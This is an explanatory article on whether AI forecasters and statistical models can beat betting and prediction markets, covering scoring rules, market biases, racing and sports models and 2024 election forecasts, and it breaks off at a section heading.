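# AI Forecasters, Betting Markets and Inside Information

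## What does it mean to beat a betting market?

A betting market lets people stake money on uncertain events such as a horse race, an election or next month's inflation figure. The odds or prices at which they bet imply a probability for each outcome, and economists have long treated those probabilities as serious forecasts. Statisticians also build models to forecast races, matches and elections. In recent years, companies and researchers have built AI forecasters, which are systems based on large language models that take in published material about a question and return a probability. An obvious test of any such model or system is whether it beats the market.

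A forecaster's result against a betting market is hard to interpret, partly because some bettors know things that nobody has published. For example, a stable hand may know that a horse is lame, or a campaign worker may have seen private polls. When these people bet, the price moves to reflect part of what they know. A forecaster with only public sources can then do worse than the market without reasoning badly. "Beating the market" also has at least three meanings, and a forecaster can succeed in one sense while failing in another.

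### From odds to probabilities

Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.80 on one tennis player and 2.10 on the opponent. Decimal odds give the total payout per unit staked, so a winning $1 bet on the first player returns $1.80, including the stake. That bet breaks even in the long run if the player's probability of winning is 1/1.80, or 0.556. The break-even probability for the opponent is 1/2.10, or 0.476.

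The two figures add up to 1.032, although exactly one of the players must win. The extra 3.2% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each figure by the total gives 0.538 and 0.462, the usual estimate of the market price, meaning the probability that the odds imply. A bettor who agrees with these rescaled figures expects to lose about 3 cents per dollar bet on either player (0.538 × 1.80 = 0.969). A bet on the first player is profitable on average only if that player's true chance of winning is above 0.556. If the true chance were 0.545, the rescaled price would be too low, but the bet would still lose money on average.

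Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets, list contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. A bookmaker takes the other side of every bet, as How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* describes, while exchanges like these match their members with one another. One member, the maker, posts an offer, and another, the taker, accepts it. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* stresses that the counterparty is never the exchange itself.

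Trading has costs even though these prices include no bookmaker's margin. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) give the example of a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the release, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, so buying both meant paying $1.04 for a guaranteed $1. The extra 4 cents is the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and it works much like a bookmaker's margin. Polymarket displays the midpoint of those two prices. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best offer is 40 cents, it shows 37%, but someone who buys immediately pays 40 cents.

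Traders also pay fees. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. That is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, and InGame (2026), a trade publication, reports about the same charge in September 2026. Polymarket uses a formula of the same form, with rates that vary by category and no fee on geopolitical questions. Traders can sell a contract before the outcome, which InGame describes as the biggest structural difference from a sportsbook.

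Even without a spread or fees, a price may differ from traders' average belief. Some buyers are hedgers, who pay a little extra for protection against a loss elsewhere. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders stake everything they have on the side they prefer, a price of p is consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 50 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Under some other assumptions about how much people stake, the price matches the average belief, so researchers have to measure how well prices predict rather than infer it from theory.

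### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that don't, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their average, 0.163. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

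Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

A Brier score on its own means little, because questions differ in difficulty. The best expected score on fair coin tosses is 0.25, while anybody can score close to 0 on whether the sun will rise. A fair comparison between a forecaster and a market therefore needs forecasts on the same questions at the same moment. In a 2026 analysis in Asterisk, it was difficult to compare the real-money exchanges with forecasting sites that use play money or no money, because too few questions appeared on both.

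Two qualities go into a good score. The first is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other number. The second is resolution, which is how far the forecasts separate the events that will happen from those that won't. (Confusingly, traders also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome is settled.)

In an imaginary town, it rains on 12 days out of 40. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 90% on ten of the days, and it rains on nine of them; on the other thirty he forecasts 10%, and it rains on three. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's Brier score is 0.09, better than Anna's 0.21, and only his forecasts help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. He has information that Anna lacks, perhaps from a barometer. If Anna offered to trade rain contracts at 30 cents, Ben would buy on the days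 he forecasts 90% and sell on the others, and she would lose money despite being calibrated.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Market prices are imperfectly calibrated. Their best-known fault is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) summarises Mukhtar Ali's 1977 study of more than 20,000 horse races, which found that bettors' odds overstated low chances of winning and understated high ones.

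The same pattern appears on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues examined more than 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Small errors in probability can produce large losses on cheap contracts. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is mispriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average.

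The evidence for this bias is less consistent on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the margin of error included zero. The bias was absent in sports. The result also depended on how they counted. When they pooled related contracts by event and gave every event equal weight, longshots made a profit of 4.1 cents per dollar.

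The bias also varies with subject and timing. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out, whereas sports prices in the last two days are close to calibrated. Economists have blamed the bias on misjudged small probabilities, a taste for risk, disagreement among bettors and, in Hyun Song Shin's account, bookmakers who shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from insiders. Whatever the cause, the bias undermines the simple rescaling of the tennis odds, which spreads the margin in proportion across both players. If the longshot carries more than its share of the margin, the rescaled figure overstates its chance of winning.

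### Three ways to beat a price

The simplest meaning of beating the market is getting a better (lower) average Brier score than the market price on the same questions at the same time. The second is making money after margin, spread and fees. The third is adding information, so that someone who already has the price could improve on it by also looking at the forecast.

A forecaster can score better than the market and still not make a profit, most obviously because of trading costs. Suppose the displayed price is 50 cents and the forecaster correctly puts the chance at 53%. If the best offer is 52 cents and the fee is 1.75 cents, a buyer pays 53.75 cents for a contract worth 53 cents. The right decision is not to trade, so the forecaster earns nothing despite being more accurate than the market.

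*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can score better than the market and still lose money, even without any spread or fees, because profit depends on how much the forecaster stakes on each bet. In a made-up example, ten contracts are all priced at 50 cents, and the forecaster is exactly right about one and somewhat wrong about the other nine.

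| | The one contract | Each of the nine | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Forecast | 0.80 | 0.55 | |
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.46 | |
| Expected reduction in squared error against the price | 0.0900 | −0.0065 | 0.0315 |
| Expected profit, one contract per event | 30 cents | −4 cents | −6 cents |
| Expected profit, stakes in proportion to disagreement | 180 cents (6 contracts) | −4 cents (1 contract) | 144 cents |

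The forecaster has a better average score than the market, but buying one of each contract loses 6 cents because the nine small losses add up to more than the one large gain. The score squares the errors, so the large success counts for more in the score than in the profit. Buying in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price, with six contracts where the gap is 30 points and one where it is 5, turns the loss into a profit of $1.44.

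Gu and colleagues prove that this works in general. For a single contract with price q, forecast f and outcome y (1 or 0), their result comes down to an identity that a reader can check by multiplying out:

2(f − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (f − y)²] + (f − q)²

The left side is the profit from buying 2(f − q) contracts at the price q, or selling if the number is negative. The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in squared error. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. A forecaster with a better average score than the market who sizes bets this way must therefore make money before costs. Whether any profit remains after costs depends on the spread, the fees and how far the forecaster's own orders move the price.

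The identity also explains the reverse case, in which a forecaster profits without a better score. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 90%, the forecast is much further from the truth than the price is. Buying still earns 10 cents a contract on average, because the true chance, like the forecast, is above the price. Hubáček and Šír (2020) build a betting method on this in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. Whoever posts prices must price every event, while the bettor chooses when to bet and on which side. They argue that a bettor's model should therefore aim to make errors unlike the market's, even if that makes it less accurate.

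To illustrate the third meaning, suppose a large set of contracts trades at 50 cents, and an overconfident model gives 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest. Events in the first half happen 55% of the time, and those in the second half 45%. The model's Brier score is about 0.37, far worse than the market's 0.25. But its forecasts still contain information that the price lacks. Someone who used them to replace the market's 50% with 55% for the first half and 45% for the second would score 0.2475, slightly better than the market. Trading on that information would earn an average of 5 cents a contract before costs, but the spread and fees could easily exceed that.

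A forecaster can also score well by knowing how people bet, without knowing anything about the event. In a market with a stable favourite-longshot bias, it could beat the market's average score by copying each price and adjusting it slightly, down for longshots and up for favourites.

### Efficient markets and inside information

Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information, so that nobody can use that information to profit consistently. In 1970 Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of efficiency, which differ in what information counts. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information. In the strong form, they reflect everything that anyone knows, including inside information.

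In a weakly efficient betting market, no rule based on odds alone makes money after costs. Kalshi seems to have fallen slightly short of that. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, at a time when makers paid no fee. In a semi-strongly efficient market, nobody could make money with a model built on published form, polls or news. In a strongly efficient market, even stable staff who knew their horse was lame couldn't profit from it, because the odds would already reflect the lameness by the time they came to bet.

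Hubáček and Šír point out that a perfectly efficient market would not stay efficient, because traders would have no reason to look for mistakes. We should therefore expect markets to be only partly efficient. When an insider buys, the price moves part of the way toward the value that the inside information implies, and the insider profits from the remaining gap. Such a market is not strong-form efficient, yet its price can be better informed than any estimate an outsider could make from public sources. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The efficient price of a fair coin landing heads is 50 cents, and its Brier score is as bad as that of someone who always answers 50%.

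An informed trader, who trades on better knowledge than the price reflects, can be either an analyst or an insider. Analysts gain their knowledge through work, such as building a better model of inflation from published data. Insiders have non-public knowledge because they are close to the event, as someone in a stable, a campaign, a company or an army is. A trader who pays for a private poll is harder to classify. Nobody else has that information, but anyone with the money could have ordered the same poll, so this trader counts as an analyst.

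The difference matters to an AI forecaster because it can hope to match the analyst, given the same public data and enough skill, but it can't recover a fact that appears in no public source and leaves no public trace. An observer can't tell from the price alone which kind of knowledge moved it. An order for 5,000 inflation contracts at 32 cents uses up the same offers whether the buyer has a better model or inside information from the statistics office.

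## Have statistical models beaten racing and sports odds?

Statistical models have made money betting against the odds, most convincingly in Hong Kong horse racing. Forecasting more accurately than the odds has proved harder. In football and basketball, the models described below were mostly less accurate than the last odds before the start. The profits researchers did report usually came from finding one bookmaker whose odds differed from the others', or from a clever choice of bets and stakes.

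### Bolton and Chapman's model of a race

Racetracks in the United States and Hong Kong run pari-mutuel betting. The track pools all the stakes, keeps a share called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. The public therefore sets the odds, and a horse's market price is its share of the pool. The take works like a bookmaker's margin but is much larger. If the track keeps 19%, a horse with 20% of the pool pays $4.05 per dollar bet (0.81 ÷ 0.20), and a bet on it breaks even only if its true chance of winning is 24.7%. To make money, a model has to find horses whose chances of winning are almost a quarter higher than their share of the pool.

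Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, tried to do this with a multinomial logit model, and most later racing models descend from theirs. The model gives each horse a score, which is a weighted sum of facts about the horse, its jockey and the race. A horse's performance on the day is its score plus a random amount for luck, and the horse with the highest total wins. If the luck follows what statisticians call a double exponential distribution, the chance that horse *i* wins has a simple form, in which V is a horse's score and n is the number of runners:

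P(i wins) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

In a three-horse race with scores of 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives chances of 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. If one of the weaker horses drops out, the favourite's chance rises to 73.1%. Each horse's chance depends on its opponents' scores as well as its own, and the chances always add up to 100%.

A computer searches for the weights that make the actual winners of past races most likely to have won, a method called maximum likelihood. Bolton and Chapman had only 200 races, so they also used the minor places, treating the runner-up as the winner of a race among the horses it beat. The blogger cyda (2020), in a post that shares the paper's title, reports that a horse's average speed rating explained more than any other variable, and that the weight the horse carried hardly mattered once the other variables were in the model.

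Bolton and Chapman then simulated bets on races they had not used to fit the model. Their first staking rule assumed that the estimated probabilities were exactly right, and it lost 39.5% per race. A more cautious rule lost 14.1%. A version with small bets from a fixed $1,000 lost 6.4% over 50 races, a loss well below the take. The average return became positive only when they added two filters, which skipped bets with a low expected return and horses with a low estimated chance of winning.

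That profit is weak evidence. As cyda describes the tests, Bolton and Chapman tried nine cut-offs for expected return and 26 for the chance of winning, which allows 234 combinations. With so many rules and so few races, some would probably have shown a profit by luck. Because of the favourite-longshot bias, skipping longshots also improves a bettor's returns even without a model. Bolton and Chapman wrote only that their strategy "appears to offer the promise of positive expected returns".

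### Benter's use of the public odds

The gambler Bill Benter found the paper in a university library in Las Vegas and built a far larger system to bet in Hong Kong. According to cyda's 2020 summary of Benter's 1994 report, *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, the first version used about 2,000 races. It took five person-years of work to develop a model with a significant advantage, and another five to make the operation highly profitable.

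Much of that work went into better variables. Bolton and Chapman had measured a horse's distance preference with a yes-or-no variable for whether it had run at least three of its last four races at under a mile. Benter instead predicted the horse's finishing position in each past race from everything except distance, and used the gap between the prediction and the actual result as a sign of its preference.

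Benter didn't believe that any set of variables would be enough, because insiders know about trainers' and jockeys' unannounced intentions, secret workouts, and whether a horse ate its breakfast. He expected the odds to reflect some of this information, so he treated the model and the betting public as two experts and combined their estimates.

When a model ignores the odds, the bets that look most attractive are the ones where it disagrees most with the public. These will include many of the races in which bettors know something that is missing from the model's data. If a horse is lame and only its stable knows, the model still rates it highly. The stable's friends bet on other horses, so the payout on the lame horse rises and it looks like a bargain.

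The remedy is a second logit model, fitted to past races, whose two inputs are the logarithms of the first model's probability f and the public's probability π. The combined probability of each horse is then proportional to

f^α × π^β

where the fitted weights α and β reflect how much each source contributes. Here is an invented race with both weights set at 0.5 and a take of 19%:

| | Horse A | Horse B | Horse C |
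|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Public's probability | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Combined probability | 39.9% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Payout per $1 if it wins | $2.70 | $2.70 | $2.03 |
| Expected profit by the model alone | 35% | −19% | −60% |
| Expected profit by the combination | 8% | −17% | −41% |

Horse A is still a good bet, but the expected profit has fallen from 35% to 8%. Someone who trusted the model alone would stake far too much on the horse.

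The two weights also show which source has information that the other lacks. β would be about zero if the model already contained everything in the odds, and α would be about zero if the reverse were true. Benter therefore judged a model by how much it improved on the odds when he combined the two, rather than by how well the model fitted the results on its own. A model built from newspaper tips might fit well and still be useless, because the odds already reflect what bettors read in newspapers. In another 1994 paper, Chapman applied a refined model to Hong Kong racing, compared its forecasts with the public's, and found that combining the two was most profitable.

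Both results imply that the odds held information that the models did not. They don't show how much of it was inside information, since people at the track can see a horse sweating before the race and anybody can watch a replay. According to Bloomberg's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code*, one employee of the Hong Kong computer teams watched footage of past races to find horses that should have won but had been bumped or blocked. The early models lacked this information although it was public, and the teams could get it by paying someone to watch replays, but replays would not show that a horse had missed its breakfast.

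Benter's results are the best evidence that a model can overcome a betting margin. His system bet on about 470 races a year against an average take of about 19%. It made a net profit in four of its first five seasons and lost around 20% of its starting capital in the other. Benter interpreted these results as evidence that the betting market was inefficient. Bloomberg later put the winnings at close to a billion dollars, which is hard to explain by luck.

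The size of the stakes mattered almost as much as the forecasts. The Kelly formula gives the fraction of a bettor's money to stake so that the money grows fastest in the long run. For a bet with probability p of winning at decimal odds o, the fraction is (po − 1)/(o − 1), or 4.6% for Horse A in the example. But a bettor who overestimates the advantage by more than a factor of two will lose money over time by staking the full Kelly amount. cyda reports that Benter recommended betting only part of that amount, such as a half or a third.

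In a pari-mutuel pool, a bet also lowers its own payout. Suppose the pool holds $1 million, $200,000 of it is on one horse, and the horse's true chance of winning is 27%. An additional $1 bet on that horse has an expected profit of 9%. Total expected profit peaks at about $530 with a bet of $12,000, and a bet of $25,000 loses money on average. Hong Kong suited Benter because people there bet more than $10 million on each race, so a computer team could bet a lot without lowering its own payout too much.

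### Football odds and the closing price

Football bookmakers post odds on a home win, a draw and an away win, and change them as news and bets come in. The closing odds, the last ones before kick-off, are the hardest benchmark because by then the line-ups are out and well-informed bettors have had time to bet. A forecast from Monday will usually do worse than Saturday's closing odds simply because it is older.

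Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, collected closing odds from up to 32 bookmakers on 479,440 matches played in 818 leagues and divisions from 2005 to 2015. They averaged the odds on each outcome, took the inverse as its implied probability, grouped these probabilities into narrow bands and compared each band with how often the outcome happened. The relationship was almost exactly linear. For home wins, the slope was 1.003, where 1 is ideal, and home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than the average odds implied, across the whole range of probabilities. That gap is roughly what one would expect from the bookmakers' margin.

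Good calibration of this kind doesn't rule out a forecaster with better resolution, but statisticians have had trouble building one. In 2005 David Forrest, John Goddard and Robert Simmons compared English bookmakers with a detailed statistical model in *Odds-Setters as Forecasters*, and found that the bookmakers' forecasts improved over the study period. Kaunitz and colleagues cite that paper to support their view that average odds are hard to beat, and they call the returns of earlier model-based strategies inconsistent.

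More recent methods haven't closed the gap. In *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, Hubáček (2024) rebuilt nine published football models and tested them on what he calls the largest public dataset. Their forecasts were remarkably similar, both in quality and match by match. Hubáček then built a machine-learning model that clearly beat all nine but still lagged well behind the bookmakers. All of these models worked mainly from past scores. Bookmakers also use injuries, line-ups and the pattern of bets, and because most of that is public or nearly so, the gap can't be used to measure inside information.

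The benchmark depends on which odds a researcher picks. In Asian handicap betting, the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in goals, and people bet on the adjusted result. *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025) found no favourite-longshot bias in this market, but a strong one in the same bookmakers' ordinary odds on the same matches. A model could therefore score better than probabilities taken from the ordinary odds just by correcting a known bias that the handicap odds don't have. Researchers are still studying how to convert odds into probabilities. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, 2026), for example, examines forecasts made from odds alone.

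### Betting against the bookmaker who is out of line

Kaunitz and colleagues assumed that the average of the bookmakers' odds on a football match was about right, and looked for single bookmakers who offered much more, rather than forecasting matches themselves. If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the implied probability is 50%. Their rule subtracts five percentage points, which gives 45%, and bets if any bookmaker offers more than 1/0.45, or 2.22. Going by the 3.4-point gap they had measured, the true chance of such a home win is about 46.6%, so a bet at 2.22 should earn about 3.5%.

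They tested the rule in four settings, always with a notional or real stake of $50.

| Setting | Bets | Return | Random bets at the best odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 (simulated) | 56,435 | 3.5% | −3.3% |
| Odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 (simulated) | 6,994 | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Checked by hand at the bookmaker, no money staked, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% | |
| Real money, April to September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% | |

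As the last column shows, a bettor in the second setting who picked matches and outcomes at random, but always took the best odds among all the bookmakers, roughly broke even. Taking the best odds removed the bookmakers' margin without any skill at predicting results.

The profit in the long simulation is too large to be luck. The researchers chose the five-point deduction because it worked well in simulation, but six points would have been equally profitable, and the later tests used new matches. The real-money evidence is weaker. The 265 bets made $957.50, which is a 7.2% return if every bet was $50. The paper reports 8.5%, possibly because some stakes were smaller. With the bets made without money included, the return was 6.2% on 672 bets, and random betting would have done at least as well about one time in 11.

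In the ten-year simulation, the average odds implied that 45.9% of the chosen bets would win, but 44.4% did. Over 56,435 bets, that gap is far too large to be chance. The bookmakers offering more generous odds than average were evidently right to some extent, perhaps because they had reacted sooner to news. But in the six-month sample, more bets won than the average odds implied (47.6% against 46.5%), so the ten-year result is weak evidence of a general pattern.

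The profit ended because, within months of the first real bets, bookmakers began to inspect the group's bets by hand, refuse them or cap the stakes. Sportingbet set a maximum of $1.25 on one bet, and Betway allowed $10.45 on another. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up the experiment, called the market rigged, and asked governments to make bookmakers either admit that they ban successful customers or stop doing it. The policy makes sense for bookmakers, who pay when customers win, but it means that posted odds can be wrong for years without anyone being able to make much money from the error.

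Their strategy made money against individual bookmakers by relying on the average price across all of them. It used no information about football that the average price lacked.

### Training a model to disagree with the odds

Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2019), in *Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning*, did build a forecasting model, for games in the American basketball league, the NBA. Like Hubáček and Šír's 2020 method, it was meant to make errors unlike the market's, so they rewarded it during training for differing from the bookmaker. Where t is the model's probability, r the result (1 or 0) and m the bookmaker's probability, training minimised the average of

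(t − r)² − γ(t − m)²

The first part is the ordinary squared error. The second part subtracts a reward for distance from the bookmaker's estimate, and the researchers set the size of that reward with γ.

A little algebra shows what this does. If the true probability is p and γ is below 1, the expression is smallest on average when

t − m = (p − m)/(1 − γ)

Suppose the bookmaker's probability is 50%, the true one is 55% and γ is 0.6. The best answer under this rule is 62.5%, so training pushes even a perfectly informed model to overstate its disagreement with the bookmaker by a factor of 2.5. The model still favours the correct side of the bet, but its probability is wrong. At γ = 1 the squared terms in t cancel, so no penalty limits the disagreement and the model's answers move toward 0% or 100%.

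The experiments used games from 2000 to 2014. For each season from 2006 on, the researchers trained the model only on earlier seasons and tested it on that season's games, for a total of 9,093 test games. The odds from 2010 on were closing odds from Pinnacle, a bookmaker with small margins, and earlier odds came from several bookmakers. The table below shows results from Hubáček's thesis for a neural network that used individual players' statistics, but not the odds, as inputs.

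| γ | Winners picked correctly | Return, optimised stakes | Return, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.4% | −5.1% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | 1.7% | −1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | 1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −1.9% | −2.6% |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the time, and the model was less accurate than that at every setting. Moderate disagreement with the odds made it even less accurate but more profitable. It overcame the bookmakers' margin only with optimised stakes, which spread the money across the games in each round to get the most expected profit for the risk. With equal stakes, all 24 versions Hubáček tested lost money.

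The thesis reports a standard error of 0.14 points for its 1.7% return, but that figure only measures how much the result changed when Hubáček trained the network ten times and bet on the same games. It leaves out the luck in the games themselves. In the thesis's computer simulations, the return on a round of 15 games had a variance of about 0.1. If real rounds varied as much, the standard error over the roughly 600 rounds in the test would be about 1.3 points, and a gain of 1.7% could easily be luck. Every version with γ between 0.4 and 0.8 made a profit with optimised stakes, so the profit didn't come just from picking one lucky setting. But all of those versions bet on the same games, so their results aren't independent confirmation.

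Hubáček also tried leaving out games where the model's probability was close to 50%. A moderate filter raised the player-based models' return to more than 3%, but a slightly stricter one turned it into a loss of more than 5%. A real advantage ought to be less sensitive to small changes in the filter.

### Do the profits survive scrutiny?

Luck makes it hard to tell whether a model has a small advantage over the odds. A bet at about even odds has a standard deviation close to its stake, so the average return on n such bets has a standard error of about 1/√n. After 1,000 bets, that is 3.2 percentage points. Detecting a true advantage of 2% at the usual threshold of two standard errors takes about 10,000 bets. In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2023) offer the sensible hypothesis that bettors should choose models by calibration rather than by how many winners they pick.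 But they ran their betting experiments on a single NBA season, which has too few games to show whether a small profit is due to skill or luck.

A data error can also make a strategy look profitable. In 2023 Ramirez and colleagues reported that they could make money betting on tennis with a "buzz factor", which compares a player's Wikipedia page views on the day before a match with the player's usual number. Clegg and Cartlidge (2025), in *Not feeling the buzz*, reproduced the results exactly from the same data, but found that much of the profit came from a single bet on Polona Hercog, at odds that were far too long because of an error in the data. With that error corrected, the strategy no longer made money, although the buzz factor still predicted where bookmakers had mispriced players.

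Any strategy that searches for unusually high odds will also tend to find errors and outdated odds. When Kaunitz and colleagues checked the odds on their screen against the bookmakers' own websites, about 30% had already changed. They reran their simulation with a random 30% of matches removed, and it stayed profitable. This test is too lenient, because bookmakers don't correct odds at random and probably correct the most generous ones first. The real bets avoided this problem because a person confirmed the odds before placing each one, but there were only 265 of them.

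In Quintao (2025), a student thesis on the NBA, machine-learning models failed to outperform the closing odds. A separate program looked for mispriced odds over 112 days, and the most successful simulation of betting on them returned 49,365%, enough to turn $100 into about $49,000. A bettor could not collect that return from a bookmaker that limits winners to a few dollars.

The racing evidence has the same problem with compounding. Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Costing the impact of duration misperception in market prices*, studied 4,736 races and argued that bettors neglect how long it has been since a horse last won. Their simulated bets returned 16.27%, or 932.5% when they reinvested the winnings. The lower figure is more informative because the higher one assumes that increasingly large bets don't move the odds. Even 16% is a high return from information printed in any form guide, and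 it comes from a simulation rather than years of real betting like Benter's.

It does suggest that racing odds still contained some mistakes three decades after Bolton and Chapman published their model. But *Pari-mutuel betting markets* (Ziemba, 2023) describes professional syndicates that now use optimisation models and bet on races much as hedge funds trade. Their bets go into the same pool as everybody else's. When Benter started, the public odds mostly reflected people's opinions, including those of some people with friends in the stables. A new model today has to add information to odds that already reflect bets based on other models.

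## Have election and economic models beaten prediction markets?

Election models have beaten some prediction markets and lost to others. In the 2024 US presidential race, the large markets scored better than the best-known poll-based models. From 1988 to 2004, a simple poll-based model did better than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa. Both results rest on very few elections, so they are much weaker evidence than results from thousands of horse races. On inflation and unemployment, Kalshi's prices have been about as accurate as professional forecasts.

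### The 2024 presidential election

Poll-based models average the published polls, correct for past errors and estimate how far the result might differ from the average. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared three of these models (Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist's) with five sources of betting odds. These were Kalshi, Polymarket, the British exchange Betfair, about two dozen British bookmakers, and PredictIt, an exchange that lets each trader invest at most $850 in a contract.

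Kalshi could not list election contracts until October 4, 2024, so the national comparison covers only October 7 to November 5. Crane and Strumpf averaged each forecaster's daily squared errors. Blank cells in the table mark groups of races that a forecaster covered only partly or not at all.

| Brier score | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
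| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | | |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | | |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | | | |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | | | |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

In the national race, the four sources without PredictIt's cap all did better than the three models, and PredictIt ranked between the two groups. Crane and Strumpf think the cap hurt PredictIt because it stopped profit-seeking traders from setting the price.

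They also tested whether someone who believed a model could have made money on Kalshi. Each day, this hypothetical trader buys one contract on the side whose chance of winning is higher in the model than in the market price. If Trump costs 57 cents and the model gives him 50%, the trader pays 43 cents for a contract on Harris. In the national race, a trader following The Economist's model lost the entire stake, and traders following the other two lost 92 cents per dollar. Losses in the battleground states were 50 to 83 cents per dollar. In the Senate races, where prices and models mostly agreed, the results ranged from a loss of 7 cents to a gain of 5 cents, before fees.

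The models did better in the House. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were more accurate than Kalshi's prices in 20 of them. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight there would have made 58 cents per dollar. Those contracts attracted only $236,000 in total, against $47.5 million for the presidential contests in individual states. Crane and Strumpf attribute the poor prices to the lack of money, but they concede that the sample is too small to rule out an unusually bad week for Kalshi. They note that Rajiv Sethi and colleagues found in 2025 that some statistical models beat a prediction market in less visible races. Models may have their best chance of beating a market where few people trade, although the low volume also limits how much a trader can win.

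### How much can one election prove?

The national race was a single event, and Trump won it. A forecaster's score for each day was (1 − p)², where p was the probability given to Trump, so the ranking mostly reflects who gave him the highest chance. Polymarket's price averaged 59.5%, Kalshi's about 57%, and the models' forecasts 50 to 51%. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35, Kalshi about 0.33, and the models still near 0.25. The trader who lost everything by following The Economist would then have more than doubled the money.

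Trump's victory was 1.19 times as likely under Polymarket's 59.5% probability as under a 50% probability. Someone who had thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right should therefore have become only about 54% confident in Polymarket's. If the two forecasts differed by this much at every election and 59.5% was always correct, it would take about 165 elections, on average, for the results to favour the market by 20 to 1.

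The seven battleground states provide less evidence than seven independent tests would, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, and Trump won all seven. The markets aren't independent of one another either, since traders on each can see the others' prices. The Senate races are more informative because both parties won some of the close ones. Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight in the Senate races was only 0.004.

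Kalshi supplied the study's trading data and has a commercial interest in the result. This matters less for the scores than for the analysis of individual traders, because anyone can check Kalshi's public prices.

Prediction markets' record in other elections is mixed. After they did badly in the 2022 US midterms, the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed possible explanations in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022). One was bad luck, which a single election can't rule out. Another was that bettors had overreacted to 2020, when the polls overstated support for Democrats. According to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 on big surprises for the markets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. But a few surprises are expected even when prices are well calibrated.

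Before the November 2026 midterms, polls and market prices agreed. Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, reported that Kalshi traders gave the Democrats a 69% chance of winning the Senate and 92% for the House, and that several political scientists thought the prices largely reflected the polls. After the election, Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reported a New York Times analysis which found that markets had done no better than election forecasts for most of the race. They did better near Election Day, as the polls and forecasts became stale. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that markets also beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Closing odds in football have the same advantage over forecasts made earlier in the week, even without inside information.

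### The French trader's private polls

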